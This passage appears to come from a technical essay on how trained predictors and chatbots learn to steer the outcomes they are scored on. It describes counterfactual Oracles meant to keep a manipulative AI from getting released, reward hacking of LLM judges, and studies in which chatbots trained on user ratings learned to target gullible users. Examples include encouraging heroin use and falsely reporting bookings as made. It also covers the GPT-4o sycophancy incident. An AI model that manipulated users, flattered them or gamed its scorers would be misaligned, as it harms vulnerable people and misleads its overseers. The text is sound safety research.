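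Suppose a bank has a 50% chance of a run, which rises to 90% if the newspaper prints a 90% forecast. Three rollouts announce 50% and one announces 90%, and the newspaper prints one of the four at random. If it prints the 90% forecast, that forecast matches the chance of a run and has an expected advantage of 0.12. If it prints a 50% forecast, the chance of a run stays at 50%, and the 90% forecast has an expected advantage of −0.12. The second case is three times as likely, so the average is −0.06, and training makes the 90% forecast less common. If each rollout had instead influenced its own separate bank, the 90% forecast would have had an expected advantage of 0.12.

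The result changes if steering is already common. If three of the four rollouts forecast 90%, the newspaper usually prints that forecast, and training favours it. Both 50% and 90% are fixed points, and because the rollouts share one outcome, training reinforces whichever the model forecasts more often. If the sampled forecasts lie close together and spread evenly around a typical value p, the average update moves p in proportion to f(p) − p, as in the supervised update, which leads to fixed points.

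A developer could accidentally restore the incentive. The variance term would no longer cancel if the system sampled one forecast per question, published it and compared its reward with a running average over similar questions. The incentive would also return if a company compared models on different questions, or in different weeks, and kept the one with the best live score. Han and colleagues compared all nine saved versions of each model on the same 500 questions on one day, so the unpredictability of those questions affected every version equally.

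### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Keeping training forecasts private resembles an older proposal for making powerful AI systems safe. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) consider an Oracle, an AI that can act only by answering questions. They worry that a capable Oracle could write answers that manipulate people into releasing it. They pessimistically assume that at least one possible answer would achieve this and that the Oracle is intelligent enough to find it, so their solution cannot depend on limited exploration.

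Their counterfactual Oracle works as follows. After the Oracle answers, the system occasionally hides the answer from everyone, which they call an erasure event. An automated process then waits for the real outcome and scores the answer against it. If no erasure occurs, the Oracle receives zero reward and shuts down before anyone reads the answer. With F for the quantity to predict, o for the answer, S for a proper scoring rule, and I equal to 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, the reward is:

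R = I · S(F, o)

Only erased answers can earn a reward, and nobody reads them, so they can't affect F. The expected score is therefore highest when o is the average value of F given that nobody reads the answer. A bank forecaster trained this way would announce how likely a run would be if the newspaper printed nothing.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. If nobody sees the prediction, the companies make profits of 25, 24 and so on down to 0. If people see it, a company's profit becomes 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the prediction. The network learned only from erased predictions, which nobody saw. Its error on those fell to zero, but its error on published predictions did not. For a company that would make 6 without a published prediction, the network predicts 6, and the company makes 7.8 if that prediction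 is published. A prediction of 10.5 would be self-fulfilling. By these formulas, the average squared error on published predictions settles at about 19.

The published answers are therefore wrong about what happens after people read them. Whether that is a fault depends on the question. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask about future risks want predictions that lead to the predicted outcome being prevented. A counterfactual Oracle gives a hospital the prediction it wants about which patients will return without follow-up care, but it does not give a commuter the journey time to expect once other people have read the forecast.

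Erasures also limit training data. If a system answered 500 questions a day and erased 1% of them, it would have five scored questions a day to learn from and would withhold five answers from its users. FutureWorld avoids this trade-off by using questions whose answers nobody is waiting to read. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* instead proposes making erasures only in the imagined world that an agent uses for planning. That requires an agent that plans with a model of the world, so it doesn't apply directly to a model that learns from sampled rewards.

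Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, pointed out that an erasure means that the developer has selected the current question for training. He connected the proposal to Paul Christiano's earlier idea of counterfactual oversight, in which people label a random sample of a system's decisions and train on those. *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* specifies that the sample is chosen after the system has decided, so any decision might become training data. In FutureWorld, by contrast, the training questions are separate from those that users would ask. A capable model might be able to tell them apart and behave differently when people will read its forecasts.

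The guarantee can also fail if another forecast replaces the erased one. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against responding to an erasure by asking a second Oracle the same question. The first Oracle might account for this and predict what will happen after people read the second answer, which restores the influence the erasure was meant to remove. Two companies that erase answers independently could cause the same problem by accident. When one company hides its forecast of a bank run, the other may publish one, so each model learns from outcomes that the other has influenced. If both models came from similar training, each could be learning about the effects of forecasts like its own.

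A model trained only on answers that nobody reads cannot influence outcomes during training, so incentive-based predictions and the sampling argument both imply that its rewards will not favour steering. The two approaches can still lead to different predictions about what the model will do once people read its answers. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* argues that counterfactual Oracles are safer to the extent that training makes them ignore the consequences of their predictions, and that this depends on the exact counterfactual, how the model represents it, and interactions between several Oracles.

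### Levers other than the forecast

Armstrong and O'Rourke also propose a low-bandwidth Oracle, which can choose only from a short list of answers that its designers consider safe. This restriction makes it hard for the Oracle to persuade anyone to release it but doesn't prevent self-fulfilling forecasts. An Oracle that can say only which stock will rise most may still cause that stock to rise. Armstrong and O'Rourke advise against asking questions where naming an unlikely possibility makes it likely.

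Agents with tools can influence outcomes even if nobody reads their forecasts. An agent that can post messages, submit forms or place bets could directly affect an event that has not been resolved. If the question is how often people will search for a phrase, the agent's own searches would add to the count, though a few searches would rarely change the answer. A Python tool could also give an agent influence if its code can reach systems outside the training environment. None of these routes would help on a question that has already resolved unless the agent could alter the stored answer.

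An agent could also change what the scoring system records without changing the event. FutureWorld reads outcomes from the websites that supplied the questions, so an agent able to edit one of those pages could make a wrong forecast look right, but the agent's search tool doesn't allow edits. In OpenForecaster's training, another language model judges whether the answer matches the correct one, and the model being trained could learn to phrase wrong answers so that the judge accepts them. Chandak and colleagues checked samples by hand and found the judgments accurate at least 95% of the time. Turtel and colleagues add a reward for the quality of the model's explanation in some of their training, which gives the model an incentive to write explanations that the assessing program rates highly. Such exploits are reward hacking and are possible even when the event is long past.

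Nobody appears to have published a count of how many questions in a forecasting dataset have outcomes that a published forecast could influence, or by how much. The number would probably vary widely with the dataset's topics. About 34% of the training questions in *Do Your Own Research* concern cryptocurrency and finance, where prices can respond to forecasts, and 40% concern politics, while others concern the weather. Counting them would require judging each question's likely audience and how that audience could respond, and the result would change with the forecaster's reputation. Most current systems train on resolved questions, whose outcomes a forecast can't influence, whatever the topic.

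## What happens when only a few training cases can be influenced

A developer who trains a predictor on open questions and publishes its forecasts might find that only one question in fifty has an outcome the forecast could change. Training would then rarely sample a forecast that steers the outcome, which seems to offer some protection against the predictor learning to steer. The closest experimental test of this idea used chatbots. A chatbot that learns from user ratings is in a similar position to a predictor scored on outcomes, because its answer can change the rating it is scored on.

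Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on ratings from simulated users. They call a user gameable if harmful answers can get positive ratings from that user. In one experiment only 2% of users were gameable, and the model still learned to give those users harmful answers.

### Four settings with simulated users

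The main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, another language model, wrote 128,000 starting prompts for four settings.

| Setting | Starting prompts | Situation | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | 76,800 | A user describes a problem such as gambling or drug use | To encourage the behaviour |
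| Booking-assistance | 12,800 | The booking tool fails, and the user can't see the error | To claim success or talk the user out of booking |
| Action-advice | 25,600 | A user wonders whether to try something harmful | To leave out the risks |
| Political-questions | 12,800 | A user's question reveals a political leaning | To agree, however extreme the view |

No run used the same prompt twice, so the model could not succeed by memorizing which answers earned rewards on which prompts. A language model played the user and rated each answer from 1 to 10. Its instructions described what the user wanted. In the overspending version of therapy-talk, for example, gameable users wanted the chatbot to approve of the spending, while all other users wanted it to advise against the spending.

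### Learning from the best and worst answers

Williams and colleagues trained the model with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method that Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues designed for feedback that marks single answers as good or bad. In each round, the model holds 160 conversations per environment, one per starting prompt. The best-rated sixteenth are labeled as good examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as bad ones. The model trains on these once, and the next round starts with the updated model.

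For an answer y to prompt x, let r = log[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)], where π₀ is a fixed reference copy of the model. If the answer has become more likely than it was under the reference copy, r is positive. With σ for the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, the loss is, apart from constant weights:

good answer: 1 − σ(β(r − z))

bad answer: 1 − σ(β(z − r))

Here z measures how far the model as a whole has moved from the reference copy, and β sets how sharply the loss responds. Reducing this loss makes good answers more likely and bad ones less likely, so each step points in the same direction as a REINFORCE step. REINFORCE scales the step by the reward, whereas KTO uses the reward only to choose and label the examples. The size of a KTO step depends on how far the answer's probability has already moved.

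The selection step can give rare cases more weight, because the published pseudocode ranks all of a round's conversations together. If 2% of users are gameable, they could supply up to 32% of the good examples or of the bad ones, since each group is 6.25% of the total. At the start of training they would probably supply many of the bad ones, because the model gives responsible advice, which these users dislike. Training would then make responsible answers to such users less likely before the model had produced any harmful ones. The sampling argument concerns which behaviour gets reinforced, but penalizing the usual behaviour also shifts probability to the alternatives, including ones the model has not yet tried.

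### What the models learned

Before training, almost all of the model's answers were unproblematic, apart from some in action-advice and a tendency to agree with users about politics. When every user was gameable, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme with further training. In therapy-talk, the trained model told a chef recovering from a heroin addiction that a small dose before a critic's visit was a great idea. In action-advice, it told a transplant patient that skipping one dose of immunosuppressant would probably make little difference. The same pattern appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters.

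Williams and colleagues then mixed gameable users with others in therapy-talk. The starting prompt included notes that described gameable users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, while other users came across as independent. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model encouraged harmful behaviour in those users and continued to advise the rest appropriately. In an online post about the work, also titled *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, the researchers report that the harm to gameable users barely changed as their share of the population varied.

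They suggest that the number of gameable examples matters more than the fraction, just as a language model can learn about Paris even if less than 5% of its training text is about Paris. This fits the earlier formulas, in which making levers fifty times rarer has the same effect as making the training run fifty times shorter. Rarity of this kind delays the predictor's discovery that it can influence outcomes, but doesn't prevent it if the run is long enough.

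Targeting also made the change hard to detect. On standard tests of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and toxic language, the model trained with 2% gameable users scored about the same as the original. Similarly, a forecaster that exaggerated only on the few questions it could influence would look honest on a test of mostly other questions.

### How cues confine a behaviour to a small group

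Suppose a harmful answer gains a points of rating from a gameable user and loses b points from anyone else. If a fraction g of users are gameable and the model can't tell them apart, harmful answers pay only when:

g a > (1 − g) b

With g at 2%, the average reward for the harmful answer is positive only if a is more than 49 times b. Below that ratio the average is negative, so the rarity of cases that can be influenced protects users however long training lasts.

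If the prompt contains a cue that distinguishes gullible users from the independent majority, the majority's ratings no longer keep a language model from learning to influence the gullible users. The model's output probabilities depend on its input, so an update after a conversation with a gullible user mainly affects similar prompts. If the update also makes the model more encouraging towards independent users, their low ratings counteract that change. Their ratings don't discourage the model from being more encouraging only towards gullible users, so the best-scoring policy treats the two groups differently.

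The cue that identifies gameable users can be arbitrary. Williams and colleagues ran follow-up tests with equal numbers of both kinds of user, whose notes differed only in favourite colour. The model learned that users who liked red were gameable and users who liked blue were not, and it learned this faster than it had learned to target gullible users. The researchers suspect that the word "gullible" made the model more careful. When they removed the notes and made users' messages hard to tell apart, the model struggled in one-turn conversations but managed with two turns.

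In the hardest version, both groups started with identical prompts, and the model could tell them apart only by how they replied. It gave harmful answers in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others. Williams and colleagues expect these rates to depend on the mix of users. With equal numbers of each, about 79% of the users who received harmful answers were gameable. If the rates stayed the same but gameable users made up 2% of the population, that share would fall to about 7%. Harmful answers would then increase average reward only if a were more than 13 times b.

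The 2% experiment used an explicit cue, and the tests with weak cues used a 50% mix, so neither shows what happens when gameable users are both rare and hard to recognize. In forecasting, the cue would often be strong, because the text of a question usually shows whether it concerns a small bank or tomorrow's temperature, and a model could learn to exaggerate only for banks. It would be harder to tell a bank with nervous depositors from one with calm depositors.

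### Finding the behaviour by random sampling

The best-rated answers often went directly against the model's safety training. Williams and colleagues point out that the method explored only by random sampling, and they had not assumed that the behaviour would emerge. Because it emerged within a few rounds, they suggest that KTO may be good at identifying how "subtle changes in the initial (unproblematic) model outputs" raise the reward.

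On this account, the model came to endorse heroin gradually. Some of its early answers were slightly more sympathetic to the user's wishes than others and got slightly better ratings. Training on those ratings made the model more sympathetic, and each small shift made more extreme answers likely enough to be sampled in the next round. A test of the original model would have found almost no harmful answers, but training still reached them because the milder answers were common enough to reinforce.

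Attempts to filter the training data support this explanation. Williams and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before each update. In therapy-talk, the filter caught most of them, but the trained model still learned to encourage harmful behaviour, and the filter eventually rejected almost all of its conversations. The researchers think the model extrapolated from seeing mildly harmful answers get better ratings than harmless ones. In booking-assistance, filtering stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but it learned to discourage users from booking instead.

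Adding safety-training examples to keep the model from exploring harmful answers did little to reduce harm in therapy-talk, even when the examples made up as much as 75% of the training data. They did improve the model's benchmark scores, which could mislead a developer who relied on those scores.

These results show that a developer cannot sample the starting model, see no harmful behaviour and conclude that training won't produce it. The sampling argument still holds, because training acted only on answers the model had given. But the relevant ε was the probability of a slightly more accommodating answer, which was far higher than the probability of recommending heroin.

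Williams and colleagues expect methods that explore better to make manipulation more effective. In their early experiments, a variant of expert iteration, which trains only on the best conversations, gave similar results but learned more slowly and less reliably.

### When a policy-gradient method replaces KTO

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters on versions of three of the four settings, all except booking-assistance, using GRPO instead of KTO. Half of the users were gameable, so the experiment did not test what happens when gameable users are rare.

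Harmful behaviour still emerged, but not reliably in every model. In therapy-talk, larger models exploited gameable users less, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation. In action-advice and political-questions, larger models exploited them more, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.72. The therapy-talk prompts cast the chatbot as a therapist and stated that some users were vulnerable, which seems to have made larger models more cautious. In the other two settings, models had to infer from users' style which of them wanted validation or agreement, and larger models were better at that. Making the action-advice prompts more like the therapy-talk ones moved the correlation towards the therapy-talk result.

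To test whether safety training had protected the models, Eshuijs and colleagues also trained two 7-billion-parameter models without prior safety training. Both became about as exploitative in therapy-talk as the smallest safety-trained models, while safety-trained models of the same size showed little or no exploitation. Safety training had apparently made harmful answers too rare in the samples for GRPO to reinforce, as the sampling argument predicts.

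The protection did not always last. Exploitation by a 4-billion-parameter model did not increase for the first half of training, then rose sharply and overtook that of the smaller models. Its early answers showed no sign of this, and across all 11 models the initial answers did not reliably predict which would become exploitative. Eshuijs and colleagues checked 100 answers per model in each setting, which is too few to rule out a low starting rate, because a behaviour with a 1% probability would be missing from 100 answers more than a third of the time.

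They attribute the difference from the earlier results to how KTO and GRPO choose examples. KTO takes the highest and lowest ratings from 160 prompts, so a rare harmful answer can enter training if it scores well. GRPO compares only answers to the same prompt, and they conclude that it can reinforce only what a model consistently generates. That conclusion is too strong, because standard GRPO gives one answer out of five an advantage of 2 if it scores higher than four equal ones, however small its lead.

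A stronger reason is that five equally responsible answers to a gameable user provide no training signal under GRPO, whereas KTO can mark them as bad because other users gave higher ratings. GRPO provides a signal only once the model varies its answers to that user. The runs were also short, at about 3,000 sampled answers each, and no experiment trained the same model with both methods. The results therefore suggest that the training method affects how much protection comes from gameable users being rare, but they don't show by how much.

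### Feedback from real users

Both studies used simulated users. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some settings are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always fails and harmful actions that users always enjoy. They aimed to show that such behaviour can emerge, not to estimate how often it would.

An April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, provides some evidence from a real product. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel anger and urge impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it on April 28. Among other changes, the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding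 sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift.

The update did well in offline evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy among its release checks and relied on the positive results. Choosing the model that users like best in a trial is also a form of selection, and it rewards agreeable answers in the same way as the training signal did.

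This incident shows that real ratings can push a widely used model towards pleasing people. It is weaker evidence about what happens when only a few cases can be influenced, because people noticed the sycophancy within days in ordinary use and OpenAI did not report that the model had targeted a small group. Several changes took effect together, so outsiders cannot tell how much the ratings contributed. OpenAI said that users' stored memories sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Such memories could serve as cues, like the notes in therapy-talk.

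OpenAI's earlier statement *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. That might discourage flattery that users later regret. However, a delayed reward also captures slower kinds of influence, such as gradually changing what users want, that immediate ratings would leave out.

Two other studies show that small influences on training can change a model's answers. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training a chatbot on a reward based partly on users' "love" reactions. Messages that had earned these reactions often ended with a phrase such as "bye, sending love!" The share of answers containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% with a moderate weight on this reward, and to 2.8% with a heavy weight. With the heavy weight, the model sometimes repeated the word over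 and over. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) reports that a small volume of malicious ratings from ordinary users was enough to spread false information through a model's answers, even though those users could rate only answers the model had already produced.

### Why forecasts are harder to learn from

Influence was unusually easy to learn in the chatbot experiments because conversations lasted one or two turns, each user reacted to a single chatbot, and the rating came immediately. When Williams and colleagues optimized over up to 10 turns, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly compared with the short conversations.

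A learner can pick out a higher-scoring answer more easily when the gain is large relative to the noise in the score. Suppose a harmful answer raises a user's rating by 3 points on average, and ratings vary with a standard deviation of 2. By a standard calculation, about seven ratings of each kind of answer would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A forecast's effect on the outcome is nearly as easy to detect if it is strong. If forecasting a 90% chance of a bank run raises the actual chance from 50% to 90%, about 18 forecasts of each kind would be enough.

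Most real events have many causes, and a forecast is at most one of them. In the earlier example, forecasting 65% instead of the honest 60% improved the Brier loss by only 0.00125, while the loss on a single forecast varies by 0.1 or more. Detecting that gain would take about 155,000 forecasts of each kind. If other influences halved the forecast's effect while the honest forecast stayed at 60%, the gain would fall to about 0.0002. A learner can change before the gain is statistically significant, but with a gain this small, chance would dominate its updates for a very long time.

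When outcomes are delayed, a learner can still credit the right forecast if the system stores each forecast and later scores it against its own outcome, as FutureWorld does with a one-day wait. But it learns more slowly because each round has to wait for the outcomes. Ten rounds of chatbot training take only the computing time needed to simulate the conversations. Ten rounds of training on next-day questions take at least ten days, and a forecaster that learned only from national elections could need decades.

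## Gradual influence and all-or-nothing influence

The chatbots in the previous section reached extreme answers through many milder ones, each of which earned slightly better ratings than the last. A forecaster could learn to steer in the same way if slightly exaggerated forecasts scored slightly better than honest ones. That depends on the response curve f. If f is smooth, a small exaggeration has a small effect on the event. If readers ignore every forecast below some level and panic above it, a small exaggeration has no effect on the event and only makes the forecast less accurate.

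### Influence in proportion to the forecast

Suppose an event's probability is q = 0.4 + 0.3p, so each extra percentage point in the forecast adds 0.3 points to the chance of the event. Putting this into the expected Brier loss gives:

L(p) = 0.4p² − 0.5p + 0.4

Repeatedly retraining a forecaster on the latest outcomes moves its forecasts to a fixed point, which isn't the lowest point of this curve. If the first announced forecast is 40%, the event happens 52% of the time, so the next version forecasts 52%. The event then happens 55.6% of the time, and later versions forecast 55.6%, 56.7% and so on. The fixed point is 0.4/0.7, or about 57.1%, where the expected loss is 0.2449. The lowest expected loss is 0.2438, at a forecast of 62.5%, which raises the event's true chance to 58.75%.

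Starting from a forecast of 57.1%, each extra point lowers the average loss by about 0.0004, so a learner that follows the reward could in principle move gradually up to 62.5%. But the total gain is only about 0.0011, while the loss on a single forecast has a standard deviation of 0.07 at 57.1% and 0.12 at 62.5%. By the usual power calculation, a learner that sees only its scores would need about 120,000 forecasts at each value for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

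For a straight-line response with slope b below one half and a fixed point at p₀, the gain from steering is:

gain = b²(1 − 2p₀)² / [4(1 − 2b)]

This holds as long as the best forecast lies between 0 and 1. Halving the slope from 0.3 to 0.15 cuts the gain to about a seventh, so weak influence quickly becomes impossible to detect. The gain also grows as the fixed point moves away from 50%. With the response q = 0.55 + 0.3p, the slope is still 0.3, but the fixed point is 78.6% and the best forecast is 100%. That forecast raises the event's true chance to 85% and lowers the expected loss from 0.168 to 0.150. A learner would need about 4,200 forecasts at each value to detect the difference, about a thirtieth as many as before.

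Simulations in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* also show that accuracy depends considerably on the position of the fixed point. With straight-line responses and two outcomes, the best-scoring forecasts are sometimes quite inaccurate even when the slope is small. For slopes up to one half, the error can reach half the slope, or 15 percentage points for a slope of 0.3. With five outcomes, the position of the fixed point had a stronger, though less reliable, effect on accuracy than the strength of the influence.

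When the slope is above one half, the loss curve bends the other way. If q = 0.2 + 0.6p, retraining still settles at the fixed point, 50%, where the loss is 0.25, but this is now the worst forecast. Announcing 0% or 100% gives a true chance of 20% or 80% and a loss of 0.20. The improvement is very small near 50% and grows as the forecast moves away, so a reward-based learner would drift slowly at first and then faster. It would need about 500 forecasts to detect that 100% scores better than 50%, because a forecast of 50% always loses exactly 0.25 and only the loss at 100% has to be estimated.

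A learner with smooth influence could therefore learn to steer outcomes gradually, but how quickly varies enormously. A forecaster with weak influence over events with nearly even odds might never make noticeable progress, while one with strong influence might do so within a few thousand scored forecasts.

### A threshold that makes the forecast come true

Bank runs may work differently, because depositors could ignore moderate warnings but rush to withdraw together after a severe one. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing if the published probability of failure is 60% or lower. Any higher forecast starts a run, which raises the chance of failure to 98%.

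| Forecast | True chance of failure | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.0475 |
| 40% | 5% | 0.170 |
| 60% | 5% | 0.350 |
| 62% | 98% | 0.149 |
| 81% | 98% | 0.0485 |
| 90% | 98% | 0.026 |
| 98% | 98% | 0.0196 |

The forecasts of 5% and 98% are both fixed points, but 98% scores better because it makes the outcome more certain.

A forecaster that starts at 5% has no gradual path to 98%, because its loss rises as it exaggerates more, reaching 0.35 at the threshold. Crossing the threshold lowers the loss to about 0.16, which is still more than three times the loss of the honest forecast. Steering gives a lower loss than the honest forecast only above about 81%, where (0.98 − p)² + 0.0196 falls below 0.0475.

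Suppose the forecaster explores by adding normally distributed noise, with a standard deviation of 20 points, to a forecast of 5%. About 0.3% of its forecasts would exceed 60%, and fewer than 0.01% would exceed 81%. Only about one in 44 of the forecasts that started a run would score better than the honest forecast, so most of the runs the forecaster caused would train it not to cause them.

The bar is somewhat lower if the learner compares each score with the average score of its own noisy forecasts, as policy-gradient methods usually do. With forecasts below zero cut off at zero, the noise raises the average loss to about 0.068. A forecast of 76% or more would beat that average, and about 0.02% of samples would be that high. But noise makes forecasts less accurate, so training also pushes the learner to reduce it. With a standard deviation of 10 points instead of 20, only about one forecast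 in 50 million would exceed 60%.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that exploration resembles normal noise. The value-based learner described earlier, which picks a whole percentage at random in 10% of episodes, would soon try every forecast above 81%. A language model's forecasts may not resemble normal noise either, because it can write an argument that leads directly to 95% without first trying 40%.

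The bank's starting point also matters. If its chance of failing without a run is 40% rather than 5%, the honest forecast loses 0.24. Every forecast above the 60% threshold loses at most about 0.164, so causing a run lowers the loss as soon as the forecast crosses the threshold. With the same 20-point noise, about 16% of forecasts sampled around 40% would cross it. All-or-nothing influence is hard to discover only when the threshold is far from the honest forecast or when forecasts just past the threshold score worse than the honest one.

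Even after the learner has found the 98% forecast for the sound bank, that forecast scores only 0.028 better than the honest one, and detecting the difference from scores alone would take about 570 forecasts of each kind. The effect is much clearer in the outcomes, because almost every bank fails after the 98% forecast and almost none fail after the honest one.

### A threshold that makes the forecast fail

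In the bank example, training pulls forecasts away from the threshold. When crossing the threshold makes the forecast wrong, training instead pulls forecasts towards it. Fybish and Susnjak call this second kind of loop self-negating.

Hudson gives the example of an intensive-care unit that assigns extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. For one type of patient, the chance of death is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. No forecast is a fixed point, because if the model predicts 70% or less, 90% of these patients die, and if it predicts more, 20% die.

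Hudson notes that gradient descent would not converge here and would instead fluctuate across the threshold. A forecast just under the line is 20 points too low, so supervised updates raise it. Once it crosses, it is 50 points too high, so updates lower it. Since each downward step is 2.5 times as large as each upward one, the forecast spends about five sevenths of the time below the line. The overall death rate is then:

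(5/7 × 0.9) + (2/7 × 0.2) = 0.70

A hospital checking its records would find that the model forecast a risk of death of around 70% and that 70% of the patients died. The model would look perfectly calibrated, although no patient had a 70% chance of dying.

The best-scoring forecast is exactly 70%, with a loss of 0.13, because it is the closest the model can get to 90% without triggering care that would make the forecast inaccurate. Just above 70%, the loss is 0.41. Hudson points out that the 70% forecast also causes the highest mortality. Out of 100 such patients, 90 would die, compared with 20 if the model had forecast any higher figure.

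A learner rewarded for its score could discover this without any unusual exploration. The loss decreases as the forecast approaches 70% from either side, so the learner gets there from almost any starting point. Ordinary variation then puts some of its forecasts on each side of 70%, and a few samples from each would show which side scores better. If its forecasts have a standard deviation of two points, it does best to aim for about 66%, because going slightly over 70% raises the loss much more than falling slightly short.

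The abruptness of the response therefore doesn't determine how hard steering is to learn. The bank and the hospital both react at a single threshold, but only the hospital's forecaster can improve its score in small steps. In the hospital, the steering forecast works by preventing a response. A developer looking for dramatic self-fulfilling prophecies could easily miss it, because a forecast of 70% for a very sick patient looks cautious.

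Asking for two forecasts, one with extra care and one without, leaves the same incentive to lie as the conditional forecasts discussed earlier. Hudson points out that the best-scoring pair is 90% without care and more than 90% with it. The hospital then withholds care, and the forecaster loses 0.09 instead of the 0.16 it would have lost by being honest.

### Readers who react to the forecaster's habits

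Hudson cites *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) for the claim that training would fluctuate. Its results concern value-based learners whose rewards depend on their whole policy as well as on the action they take. But the hospital reacts to each forecast separately, so a value-based learner would record each forecast's average score and find that 70% scores best. The fluctuation comes from supervised updates, which treat the outcome as given.

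Bell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose designers choose at random each day between a careful and an aggressive driving style, without other drivers knowing which. Careful driving would probably look better, because it prevents accidents and makes journeys only slightly longer. But once many such cars are on the road and people know that they drive carefully, other drivers may cut them off, making their journeys much longer. The daily experiment can't detect this effect because other drivers respond to the car's reputation.

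Depositors could respond to a newspaper's reputation in the same way. A single forecast of 98% from a newspaper with a long record of reliability might start a run, but readers would stop believing the newspaper if it announced 98% every week. An exploratory forecast shows how people react given the newspaper's present reputation. To learn what a different reputation would do, the newspaper would have to change its habits long enough for readers to notice.

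Bell and colleagues prove that a value-based learner can settle only on a ratifiable policy, meaning one that takes only actions that are best given that policy. One of their examples adapts Newcomb's problem, a decision theory puzzle in which a predictor fills a box according to what it expects the player to do. Whatever the predictor put in the box, taking two boxes pays 5 more than taking one. However, a player who always takes one box averages 10, while one who always takes two averages 5. The learner can settle only on taking two, even if it has tried both actions many times.

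In another example, Death goes to whichever of two cities he expects the player to choose, so the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. A learner that nearly always takes its highest-valued action and otherwise picks at random never follows that policy, so its own policy never stops changing. Bell and colleagues also prove that a ratifiable policy always exists if the environment responds smoothly to the policy, but may not exist if the response has jumps.

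*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites these results as a reason to evaluate whole policies more directly, instead of learning only the value of each action. For forecasting, this suggests that a learner could fail to discover some of its influence no matter how many outputs it samples, because no single output has the effect.

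### Predictors that receive the missing gradient

Hudson ran experiments in which predictors did learn to influence outcomes. Each experiment simulated a decision-maker choosing among eight actions, with eight possible outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly initialised neural network set the true probability of each outcome after each action. The predictor forecast the outcome of each action, and the decision-maker chose an action based on those forecasts and its own randomly chosen preferences over outcomes.

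Hudson trained the predictor with the logarithmic score and differentiated through the decision-maker's choice. Each update therefore included how the forecasts affected the decision-maker's action, an effect that ordinary supervised updates leave out. As a result, the predictor did not have to discover its influence by trial and error.

The predictor's influence was also gradual because the decision-maker used a softmax, which gives better-looking actions higher probability without always choosing the best one. For example, with two actions whose expected values are 1 and 0, a softmax chooses the better one 73% of the time. If the predictor lowers that action's predicted value to 0.9, the probability falls to 71%. Small distortions therefore have small effects, which gradient descent can follow. If the decision-maker always took the best-looking action, most small distortions would change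 nothing and the gradient through the choice would be zero.

Predictors trained with no countermeasure became more accurate about the action the decision-maker took than predictors trained under any other method, because they steered the decision-maker towards actions with predictable results. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first, then fell sharply. At about the same point, the decision-maker's results stopped improving, though they kept improving under the other methods.

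Hudson explains that the distortion reinforces itself. A predictor that is inaccurate about an action scores badly if the decision-maker takes that action, so the gradient pushes the predictor to make it look unattractive. The gradient also works against correcting the forecast if a more accurate one would make the action more likely, so the initial error can persist.

Hudson tested two versions of the countermeasure, the zero-sum scoring described earlier, which rewards a predictor only for doing better than a rival. In one, the rival was an exact copy of the predictor and made identical forecasts. In the other, the predictor and its rival were the same network with different parts switched off at random, a technique called dropout, so their forecasts differed slightly. The predictor did not steer under either version.

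In a second experiment, Hudson started with predictors that had already learned to steer and tried to train them out of it. One method removed the incentive to steer by blocking the gradient through the decision-maker's choice, which is like training only on historical data. The exact-copy version of zero-sum scoring behaved almost identically, as expected, because its gradients are nearly the same. The dropout version reduced steering faster and further, and it led to better decisions. Its advantage was statistically significant over removing the incentive but not over the exact-copy version. Hudson ranks the methods by speed but doesn't say how much faster the dropout version was.

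The reason for the difference is uncertain. Hudson suggests that when two forecasts differ, the more accurate predictor gains if the decision-maker takes the action they disagree about, which could get stuck training moving again. In an earlier preprint, Hudson guessed instead that the decision-maker chose a wider range of actions during training. Under either explanation, the incentive alone doesn't determine how quickly steering disappears. Once a predictor has made an action look bad, the decision-maker rarely takes it, so few outcomes are available to correct the forecast.

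The main results barely changed when Hudson used the Brier score instead, added more rivals or pretrained the predictors on historical data. The pretrained predictors started out honest, which might seem safer, but in these experiments they still learned to steer outcomes once training supplied the gradient. The experiments don't show how often a learner would find such influence by sampling, because training gave it the gradient directly.

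### Estimating how forecasts change the world

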